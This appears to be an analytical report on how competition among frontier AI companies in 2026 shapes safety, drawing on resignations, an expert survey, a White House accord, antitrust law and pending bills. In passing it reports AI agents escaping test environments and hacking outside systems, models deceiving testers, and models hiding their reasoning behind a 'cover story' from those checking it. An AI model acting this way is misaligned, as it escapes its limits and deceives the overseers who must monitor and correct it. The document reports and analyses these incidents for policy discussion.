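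The companies hold much better evidence in the records of their A/B tests, which assign users to versions at random. If a company's tests showed that a version lowered users' wellbeing, and it kept that version because it made them return more often, its motive would be fairly clear. If it never measured wellbeing, the records would show only that it had not looked. Under its settlement, Meta must give an independent auditor "expansive access to information and resources", and an auditor with that access to a chatbot company could read its test records. Outsiders could also ask ChatGPT the same questions about products on plans with and without advertisements, and see whether companies that advertise get better recommendations.

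## What insiders and experts say about the pressure

Employees of AI companies see test results, launch schedules and internal arguments that outsiders don't, and in 2026 many of them spoke up. Their testimony is good evidence that people inside feel pressure to hurry, but weaker evidence of where the pressure comes from, because a researcher who loses an argument about a launch often doesn't learn the reason for the decision.

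### What departing staff blame

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks. He would have had less reason to join if he thought every AI company would behave the same way, so his complaint was mainly about OpenAI's priorities.

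Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly", he wrote in posts quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not fully taken in what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. According to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, he considered Anthropic's efforts sincere but thought no company could build superhuman AI responsibly without government intervention or a joint slowdown.

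That is close to the structural account, but Coxon was mostly predicting. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He feared that people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He left Anthropic after only four months, two months before his shares would have vested, so he gave up money by leaving and gained nothing from a higher valuation. Anthropic had recently said it was taking steps to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. Industry leaders responded to the warning largely by calling for a joint slowdown.

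Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about ten days before Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes, "Competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety". His example is an accident that OpenAI disclosed in July, in which a swarm of its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Benton thinks Anthropic avoided a similarly serious accident partly by luck. He was about to join METR, and he proposes more of the outside checking that METR does, though he may have chosen the job because he already believed in that remedy.

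David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 major models, blamed the company's culture when he explained his resignation in The Atlantic on 3 October. He wrote that his former colleagues "try to make good choices" but that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" (Business Standard, *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks*, 2026). He traced this to "unimpeded optimism" about fixing problems as they arise, in a company run by people who had succeeded through extreme confidence (Mint, *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*). He wanted AI companies to plan as slowly as nuclear plant operators do, with several layers of protection.

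OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that the company had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra five days before the essay appeared, after the model did badly on alignment tests and deceived people more. The same article says Robinson had hired a public relations firm, though he maintained the decision to speak was his own. He thought stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies.

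All four thought their companies were neglecting safety, but they blamed product launches, a race, competition and overconfidence. Their accounts are not all independent, since Benton says Coxon's resignation prompted him to write more. People who resign publicly are also a selected group. If 20 people left a company of 5,000 with a warning, their letters would read much the same whether 50 colleagues agreed or 2,500 did. Selection can also hide dissent. In *The Singularity Paradox*, Alberto points out that reporters follow people who move between AI companies and tend to miss those who leave the industry for good.

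### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni said the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its "near-term interest" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). Korbak said his managers had objected to how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job (Global News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

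In an open letter, the three fired OpenAI safety researchers denied leaking a story to the press about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They said they had coordinated with board members and senior executives when dealing with outsiders, and that Wang had told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

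OpenAI's research leaders answered that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and that the decision to fire the three safety researchers had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. They didn't say what the breach was in their note, which Financial Express printed in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI agreed with the researchers that the industry should commit to keeping frontier models monitorable, meaning people can still follow a model's reasoning and catch it breaking rules.

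Outsiders can't settle this dispute without the investigation's findings, because a company would probably cite a leak whether it was responding to a serious one or silencing critics. The dismissals may also discourage the remaining staff from speaking under their own names. Wang warned them that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

### What people still inside say

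Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and used to manage Benton, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) identifies such support from current staff as what set this resignation apart from earlier ones. But Hubinger did not endorse the charge of irresponsibility, saying that Anthropic was "trying its best" and that the risk from present models was low.

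Anonymous staff at Anthropic and OpenAI went further in November. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some of those models hid their reasoning or gave the people checking it a misleading "cover story". Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use or stop training new ones, and researchers said they feared executives would choose profit over safety.

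OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that it might hold back "even when it costs us". Six days after the article, Anthropic announced its pause on releases.

The technical claims deserve more weight than the fear about profit, because researchers who test a model are well placed to know whether it conceals its reasoning but can only guess what their bosses will do. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* notes that the article named no employees and included no executive's answer to that charge. Two dozen people are also a small part of two companies that employ thousands, and readers can't tell how Mills found them.

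Employees who hold shares have a financial reason to play down the danger, which makes their warnings more credible than their reassurances. On the morning the article appeared, Anthropic's shares traded below their offer price for the first time. Staff may also adapt their beliefs to their jobs without noticing. Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make today's models possible, writes that for years he believed "what I needed to believe" so that he could keep doing work he loved.

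### A panel of 272 experts

Surveys can reach people who have neither resigned nor talked to a reporter. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries for a Delphi study, a survey in which people see one another's anonymous answers and can revise their own:

1. In September 2025 the experts rated 24 risks and could explain their ratings.
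2. In October they saw how everyone had answered, with the reasons, and could change their ratings.
3. In November they did this again, and 214 of them finished all three rounds.

Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carried on as before, and once assuming sensible, affordable precautions. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

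| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with precautions | Experts who put it in their top three worries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | Outside the top five |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |
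| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% | Outside the top five |

Competition between developers or states tied for the most severe risk, although only 0.05 points separated the top five risks. It ranked lower when all the experts, whatever their speciality, chose the three risks that worried them most. People who study this competition may understand it better than their colleagues do, or they may have chosen the subject because it worried them.

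The ranking can't show that competition causes unsafe releases, because the survey defined competitive dynamics as a race that increases the risk of developers releasing "unsafe and error-prone systems". The experts were estimating how bad such a race would be.

The experts estimated that precautions would cut the chance of catastrophe from competition by more than half, and the chance from dangerous capabilities, which started higher, by about 44%. This suggests that they see the race as something policy can change. Saeri and colleagues caution that their design can't separate how treatable a risk seems from how high its initial rating was, and the experts may each have imagined different precautions.

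The experts judged users and the affected public most vulnerable, at 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk. General-purpose developers usually scored 3 or 4, and companies that supply chips, cloud computing or data mostly scored 2. The experts held developers and governments most responsible for prevention, although users and the public were the most vulnerable, which is the pattern of an externality.

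These answers may partly reflect ideas the experts already shared, though. Many of the paper's co-authors sat on the panel, and the co-authors include The Anh Han, who helped run the two-player race experiment, and Cristian Trout, who wrote the analysis of insurance. Experts who know the theory of races will tend to give answers that fit it, and reading one another's reasons for three months could strengthen this tendency. Some experts also nominated themselves, and only 163 of the 826 whom the researchers invited directly or through colleagues took part. Saeri and colleagues add that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than people with a record of accurate forecasts do.

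### Whether to leave

On 8 October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) asked researchers who put safety first to quit. He accepts that there are "real reasons to continue", such as access to information and resources, and that shareholders, profit and the race constrain chief executives. But he thinks safety teams are not slowing the race enough, and he rejects each company's argument that it must win because only it will behave well. He has an interest in the outcome because he invites people to work for organisations like LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI.

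The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) takes the opposite side in *Against SURA*. SURA is his name for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", the view that worried companies should stop and worried staff should quit whatever others do. He would prefer a worldwide pause. If that fails, he wants the most careful companies to be ahead and to spend their lead on safety research, releasing a superintelligence only at the last moment before less careful rivals catch up. That plan needs good safety teams inside the leading companies, so resignations would damage it.

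Vitalik Buterin (2026) replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* that this amounts to an ordinary race, because each side believes it is the good one and speeds up to stay ahead of the bad ones. The plan does depend on agreement about which companies are careful, and Coxon's account of Anthropic shows how easily a company's belief that it is one of them keeps it racing.

Much of the dispute is about what happens to a job after someone resigns from it. If the structural account applies to employees as it does to chief executives, a replacement will do the same work and one resignation will change little. Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, argues that someone just as good who doesn't care about extinction will take the job and concentrate on releasing the next model, while a worried researcher could work on problems that matter later. He advises people to join, but to announce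 in advance what would make them resign. He admits that he has no clear answer to why the same reasoning wouldn't justify working on more powerful models too.

A commenter thought this argument was backwards. If equally good people are waiting, a worried researcher loses nothing by going to an outside group such as METR, which is also short of talent. The commenter also doubted that equally good people are waiting, because some safety jobs stay empty or go to weaker candidates. Alexander himself undermines that premise in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, where he calls the best AI researchers "nearly irreplaceable" and worth tens of millions of dollars each, which companies would be unlikely to pay for people they could easily replace.

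The few known cases differ. After Leike left, OpenAI disbanded his team and moved its members into other groups, so no one directly replaced him. But OpenAI still cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after the company's safety chief, Johannes Heidecke, had left, and Saachi Jain, then head of safety systems, explained what was wrong with the model.

A public resignation can frighten recruits and alert politicians even if the company finds a perfect replacement. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* argues that staff protest has worked well for the little effort people have put into it, partly because companies fear losing talent. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects resignations to help the campaign for a pause, and rejects "someone else will" as an excuse whether or not they do. He accepts Alexander's strongest point, that people should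 prepare for the campaign to fail.

Companies also influence their employees. *Should I work at a frontier AI lab?*, a forum post addressed to software engineers, warns that most safety work at these companies helps or excuses the building of bigger models. In *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, Douglas (2026) argues that the companies influence people outside them too. Funders prefer to work with the companies, young researchers want mentors there, and some hesitate to criticise a possible employer. If he is right, the case for staying will seem more popular than its merits justify.

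A person who quits alone is in much the same position as a company that pauses alone. Alexander proposes that staff organise, which a group called the Coalition Of Concerned AI Staff already helps them to do. A dozen leading researchers who threaten to leave together can make a company negotiate. He adds that deals between unions attract less antitrust scrutiny than deals between companies, so researchers at two rival companies might agree to a limit that their employers' lawyers would not allow the companies to discuss.

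## Rivals' attempts to slow down together in 2026

On 12 September 2026, the heads of four competing AI developers endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another. If competition keeps these companies from being careful, they should want a rule that binds all of them and find it hard to slow down alone. The months since then are the nearest thing to a test of both predictions, but the leaders were also learning more about the danger, which could have made them more cautious even if competition had not changed. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

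### Nine hours in September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. New York time. An hour later Elon Musk, whose AI company is now called SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right", although he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m., and at 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct and the details needed work (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also agreed. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier (Parekh 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). Incentives explain this split well, because a developer that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, while Nvidia sells chips to all of them and would probably sell fewer if they all slowed.

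Amodei argued that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk, according to AP's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with desks, badges and company laptops.
2. Democratic governments and the companies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
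3. The United States seeks safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. Neither company set itself a speed limit that day. Evaluators cost a developer little compared with a month's delay, so the companies acted alone on evaluators but asked for a common rule on slowing down, as the argument from constraint predicts. Altman wrote that progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be" and that this would be well worth the cost (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*).

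Late that night, Berkowitz reported, former Trump official David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down by themselves. If they refused, he wrote, their appeals would be "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to turn regulation to their own advantage.

### The White House accord

Seventeen days later President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The signatories promised four layers of controls and audits, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

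- internal controls that monitor a model during training and use, and stop it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems

Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), and Trump called it "morally binding". It has no penalties, deadlines or named auditors.

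The accord keeps only one of Amodei's three steps, the evaluators, in a looser form, and sets no limit on speed. Huang, who had opposed a slowdown, could sign it without giving up any chip sales. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". *Incumbent Advantage*, from the newsletter AI Central, points out that every frontier developer already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. All six companies therefore agreed to a common standard once it required them to give up almost nothing.

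The accord also lets each company choose its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did under the old system. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. An auditor with a contract that size has a lot to lose by annoying its client. The same magazine reports that METR, which claims to take no money from AI companies, gets some funding from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. Neither fact shows that an evaluator has hidden anything. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that, until companies fix and publish their commitments, such auditing would remain "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled".

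### Why audits leave the race in place

In Gan's model, even perfectly honest audits would not slow the three racing developers, because the accord changes neither the prize nor the odds of winning it. They would keep spending half their computing power on making models more capable.

Audits could still make each month of work safer. If they made safety research 25% more productive and developers kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall from 75% to 63%. But because speed had become less dangerous, developers would raise the share of their computing power used for research from 50% to 61%, and the chance would fall only to 66%. Across the cases Gan tried, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the improvement.

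Turning the four layers into law would not change this result, because each developer would still choose its own speed. A voluntary promise about speed would also break down. If all three developers promised to keep to the pace that is best for them as a group, another month of delay would lower the hazard by only 0.25%, far less than the 8.3% that makes waiting worthwhile for a racing developer, so each would speed up again.

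The model probably understates what evaluators can do, because audits in the model matter only through their effect on safety work. A real evaluator with inside access to a company might also notice a secret training run, as Fudenberg and Koh hoped, and so help enforce a limit on the pace of development if the companies had one.

### Antitrust law

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and a promise by several developers to release better models more slowly looks much like such an agreement. Amodei asked the government for a waiver that would let the developers discuss joint limits on pace, as Miller (2026) explains in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) had already proposed legislation and guidance from regulators to allow such coordination,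 on the grounds that the companies were in "a furious race".

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The Associated Press reported the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Whatever its merits, the suit gives lawyers at all four companies a reason to tell their chief executives to stop posting that they agree with rivals.

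Still, antitrust law does not explain everything the companies left undone. Altman said that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption or legislation before working on safety, and that is true of anything a company can do alone. No antitrust rule prevents a developer from testing a model for longer. The waiver matters only for joint limits, which a collective-action problem requires.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, questioned antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Under existing guidance, according to Gan, the Justice Department judges qualifying research ventures and standard-setting by a "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits of cooperation against the damage to competition. Gan thinks that limits on research and safety standards should be treated differently from deals on prices or output,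 though he does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. Even the accord may raise antitrust concerns, since its signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards.

### China, shareholders and Washington

Amodei wrote in September that a slowdown within democracies "will be limited by the lead that U.S. companies have", and in November he put that lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. In Gan's model, even a 12-month delay leaves the chance of catastrophe at 47%.

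A deal with China would loosen the limit. Amodei ranked the possible agreements from easiest to hardest: a ban on obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, joint testing before release, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a general slowdown. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers while leaving each side able to deter the other. So far the two governments have got only as far as American steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed in a footnote. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that cooperation on the scale a slowdown needs is "highly unrealistic".

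Developers also have a financial reason not to slow down. Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on AI over five years, and developers must outpace competitors to earn a profit on that spending, according to Mills (2026) in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*. When she wrote in September, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares and needed steadily better models to justify their valuations.

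The American government, the only body that could bind all the leading companies at once, did not want a slowdown. In March Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, called it "a blessing" that the leading models overtook one another every week (Bloomberg Law, *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says*, 2026). He saw the race as evidence of a healthy market. In September Trump wrote, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and repeated that he would not slow AI.

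The administration has intervened in the industry, though. In June Trump issued an order and a memorandum that Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads as a more cautious stance. The order set up voluntary government checks of new models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, adds that officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in August and declined to publish it. Officials also used export controls in June to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models off the market, for twenty days by Parekh's count. A government that can withdraw one company's models can also impose a common rule, and this one has chosen not to.

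Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that after the accord Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, due to report within 120 days. That deadline falls in early February 2027. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the force is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies, and that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer and competition law, is investigating several of them. Stronger liability would give a company a reason to be careful whatever its rivals did, but only for damages up to the value of its assets.

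### Anthropic slows down alone

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company would use the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. Anthropic also adopted a rule that for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, nobody may use that model for research on later models, except for safety work.

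The rule addresses Amodei's greatest current fear, that AI will build its own successor without human involvement. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, largely because AI was helping. At that pace, a six-week delay gives up roughly as much progress as a three-month delay would have in 2025.

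Sacks's dare in September assumed that the companies would do nothing by themselves. Anthropic did announce a delay, and its shares rose 15.9% that day, though share prices move for many reasons and these had been trading for less than two weeks. Anthropic had also already received $81 billion from its new shareholders, so the delay doesn't show what it would have done before the share sale.

This is only weak evidence against the prediction that companies struggle to slow down alone. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. By Gan's formula, however, a developer that arrives six weeks behind two tied rivals has about a 31% chance of the prize instead of 33%. In this model and most others, a company already moving at its best speed loses very little by going slightly slower, so only a long delay would be a real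 sacrifice.

Google did not follow. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and one of its managers had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Hassabis had endorsed the direction of Amodei's essay, so either Google disagreed about the details or it was unwilling to slow down alone. OpenAI, which had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September, released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

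### Laws that would bind everyone

Amodei now wants Congress to write the common rule. He proposes five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and a power to block models whose safeguards are inadequate for their capabilities. The speed limit would lengthen Anthropic's 14 days to 60 to 90 days and apply to every frontier developer, and regulators could extend it further.

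Three states already have laws that mainly target secrecy. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe them. By 4 December, members of Congress had proposed three major bills, which the publication Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

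| Rule | Status | Main requirements | Incentive it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Hiding an accident becomes riskier |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Developers with over $500 million in revenue publish a framework and report incidents within 72 hours | Hiding an accident becomes riskier still |
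| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Independent audits every year from 2028 | Empty promises become easier to expose |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed in the House | A federal regulator, but no binding safety standards | Little, unless the regulator blocks a model |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed in the Senate | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | A rushed model may not reach customers first |
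| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to third parties, possible limits on the growth of capabilities | Harm to outsiders costs more, and speed may stop paying |

The state laws bind every large developer, but none limits how fast they develop AI. Their penalties are also small. New York's top fine for a first violation is $1 million, which Anthropic earned about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. If the laws work, it is because customers, courts and journalists react to what companies have to disclose.

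The MONITOR Act would affect the race more directly, since a company gains less by finishing a model early if it then has to wait for approval. But approval before release would not stop a company from using a new model internally to build the next one. Of the proposals here, only Amodei's waiting period and the SAFE AI Act's possible limits address that internal use, so they are the closest to Gan's common rule.

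Such rules also need tools that do not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, argued that OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework lists duties that must be carried out in sequence, without stating their prerequisites. An audit is of little use until people agree what the auditor should measure, and a limit on the speed of AI development needs an agreed way to measure that speed.

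Congress is slow as well. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, which is as long as the takeoff period in Gan's baseline. The White House has asked Congress to override state AI laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House National AI Policy Framework Calls for Preempting State Laws*, while none of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. Democrats take control of Congress in January, as Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) notes, but any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to pass without it.

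### A trap or a moat

Some critics think the leading companies want regulation because it protects them. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, warns that they could use safety worries to lobby for an anti-competitive "moat". AI Central expects the companies to write the accord's terms and then turn them into law, so that smaller rivals have to build from scratch what the signatories already own. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objects to rules written "by a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Gomez competes with those companies, so he has a motive to object, but his objection could still be right.

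Their best argument is that a speed limit that slows every developer by the same amount doesn't change their order, so the company in the lead can expect to stay there. Amodei made his proposal when Anthropic was, in Karpf's view, winning the race. Karpf objects to letting the companies set the pace, but he is not against regulation. He thinks that an unregulated race to win customers and investors is "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes".

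Defenders can reply that Amodei's rules target frontier companies, so a start-up would face them only after it had become large and dangerous. New York's law exempts any developer with revenue below $500 million. A speed limit also constrains the fastest companies most. A company that wanted only to keep out competitors had no need to delay its own training, though six weeks is a small sacrifice for a good reputation.

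One person can have both motives, and nobody can tell from speeches which is at work, since a company trapped by competition and a scheming one would both ask for a common rule. But the two kinds of company should behave differently in at least two ways.

A cartel makes money by selling less and charging more. A real slowdown would move computing power from research to customers, giving the companies no reason to raise prices. Critics who see the accord as a cartel would be right if research spending continued after an agreement while prices rose, and its defenders would be right if the share of computing power used for research fell and customers got more. Evaluators inside the companies could publish that share, but the accord does not require them to.

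Lobbying on particular bills is the other test. A company that wants regulation to shield it from competitors should support paperwork that costs every developer about the same, ask for it to cover small rivals and publishers of free models, and fight any limit on its own training. A company trapped in a race should accept a limit that binds only the largest developers, let an agency it does not control enforce it, and keep supporting it after losing the lead. OpenAI has already dropped its opposition to safety bills in California, according to AI Central, which fits both explanations. Its position on the SAFE AI Act's limits would be more informative, as would Anthropic's if another company's model were ahead at the time of the vote.
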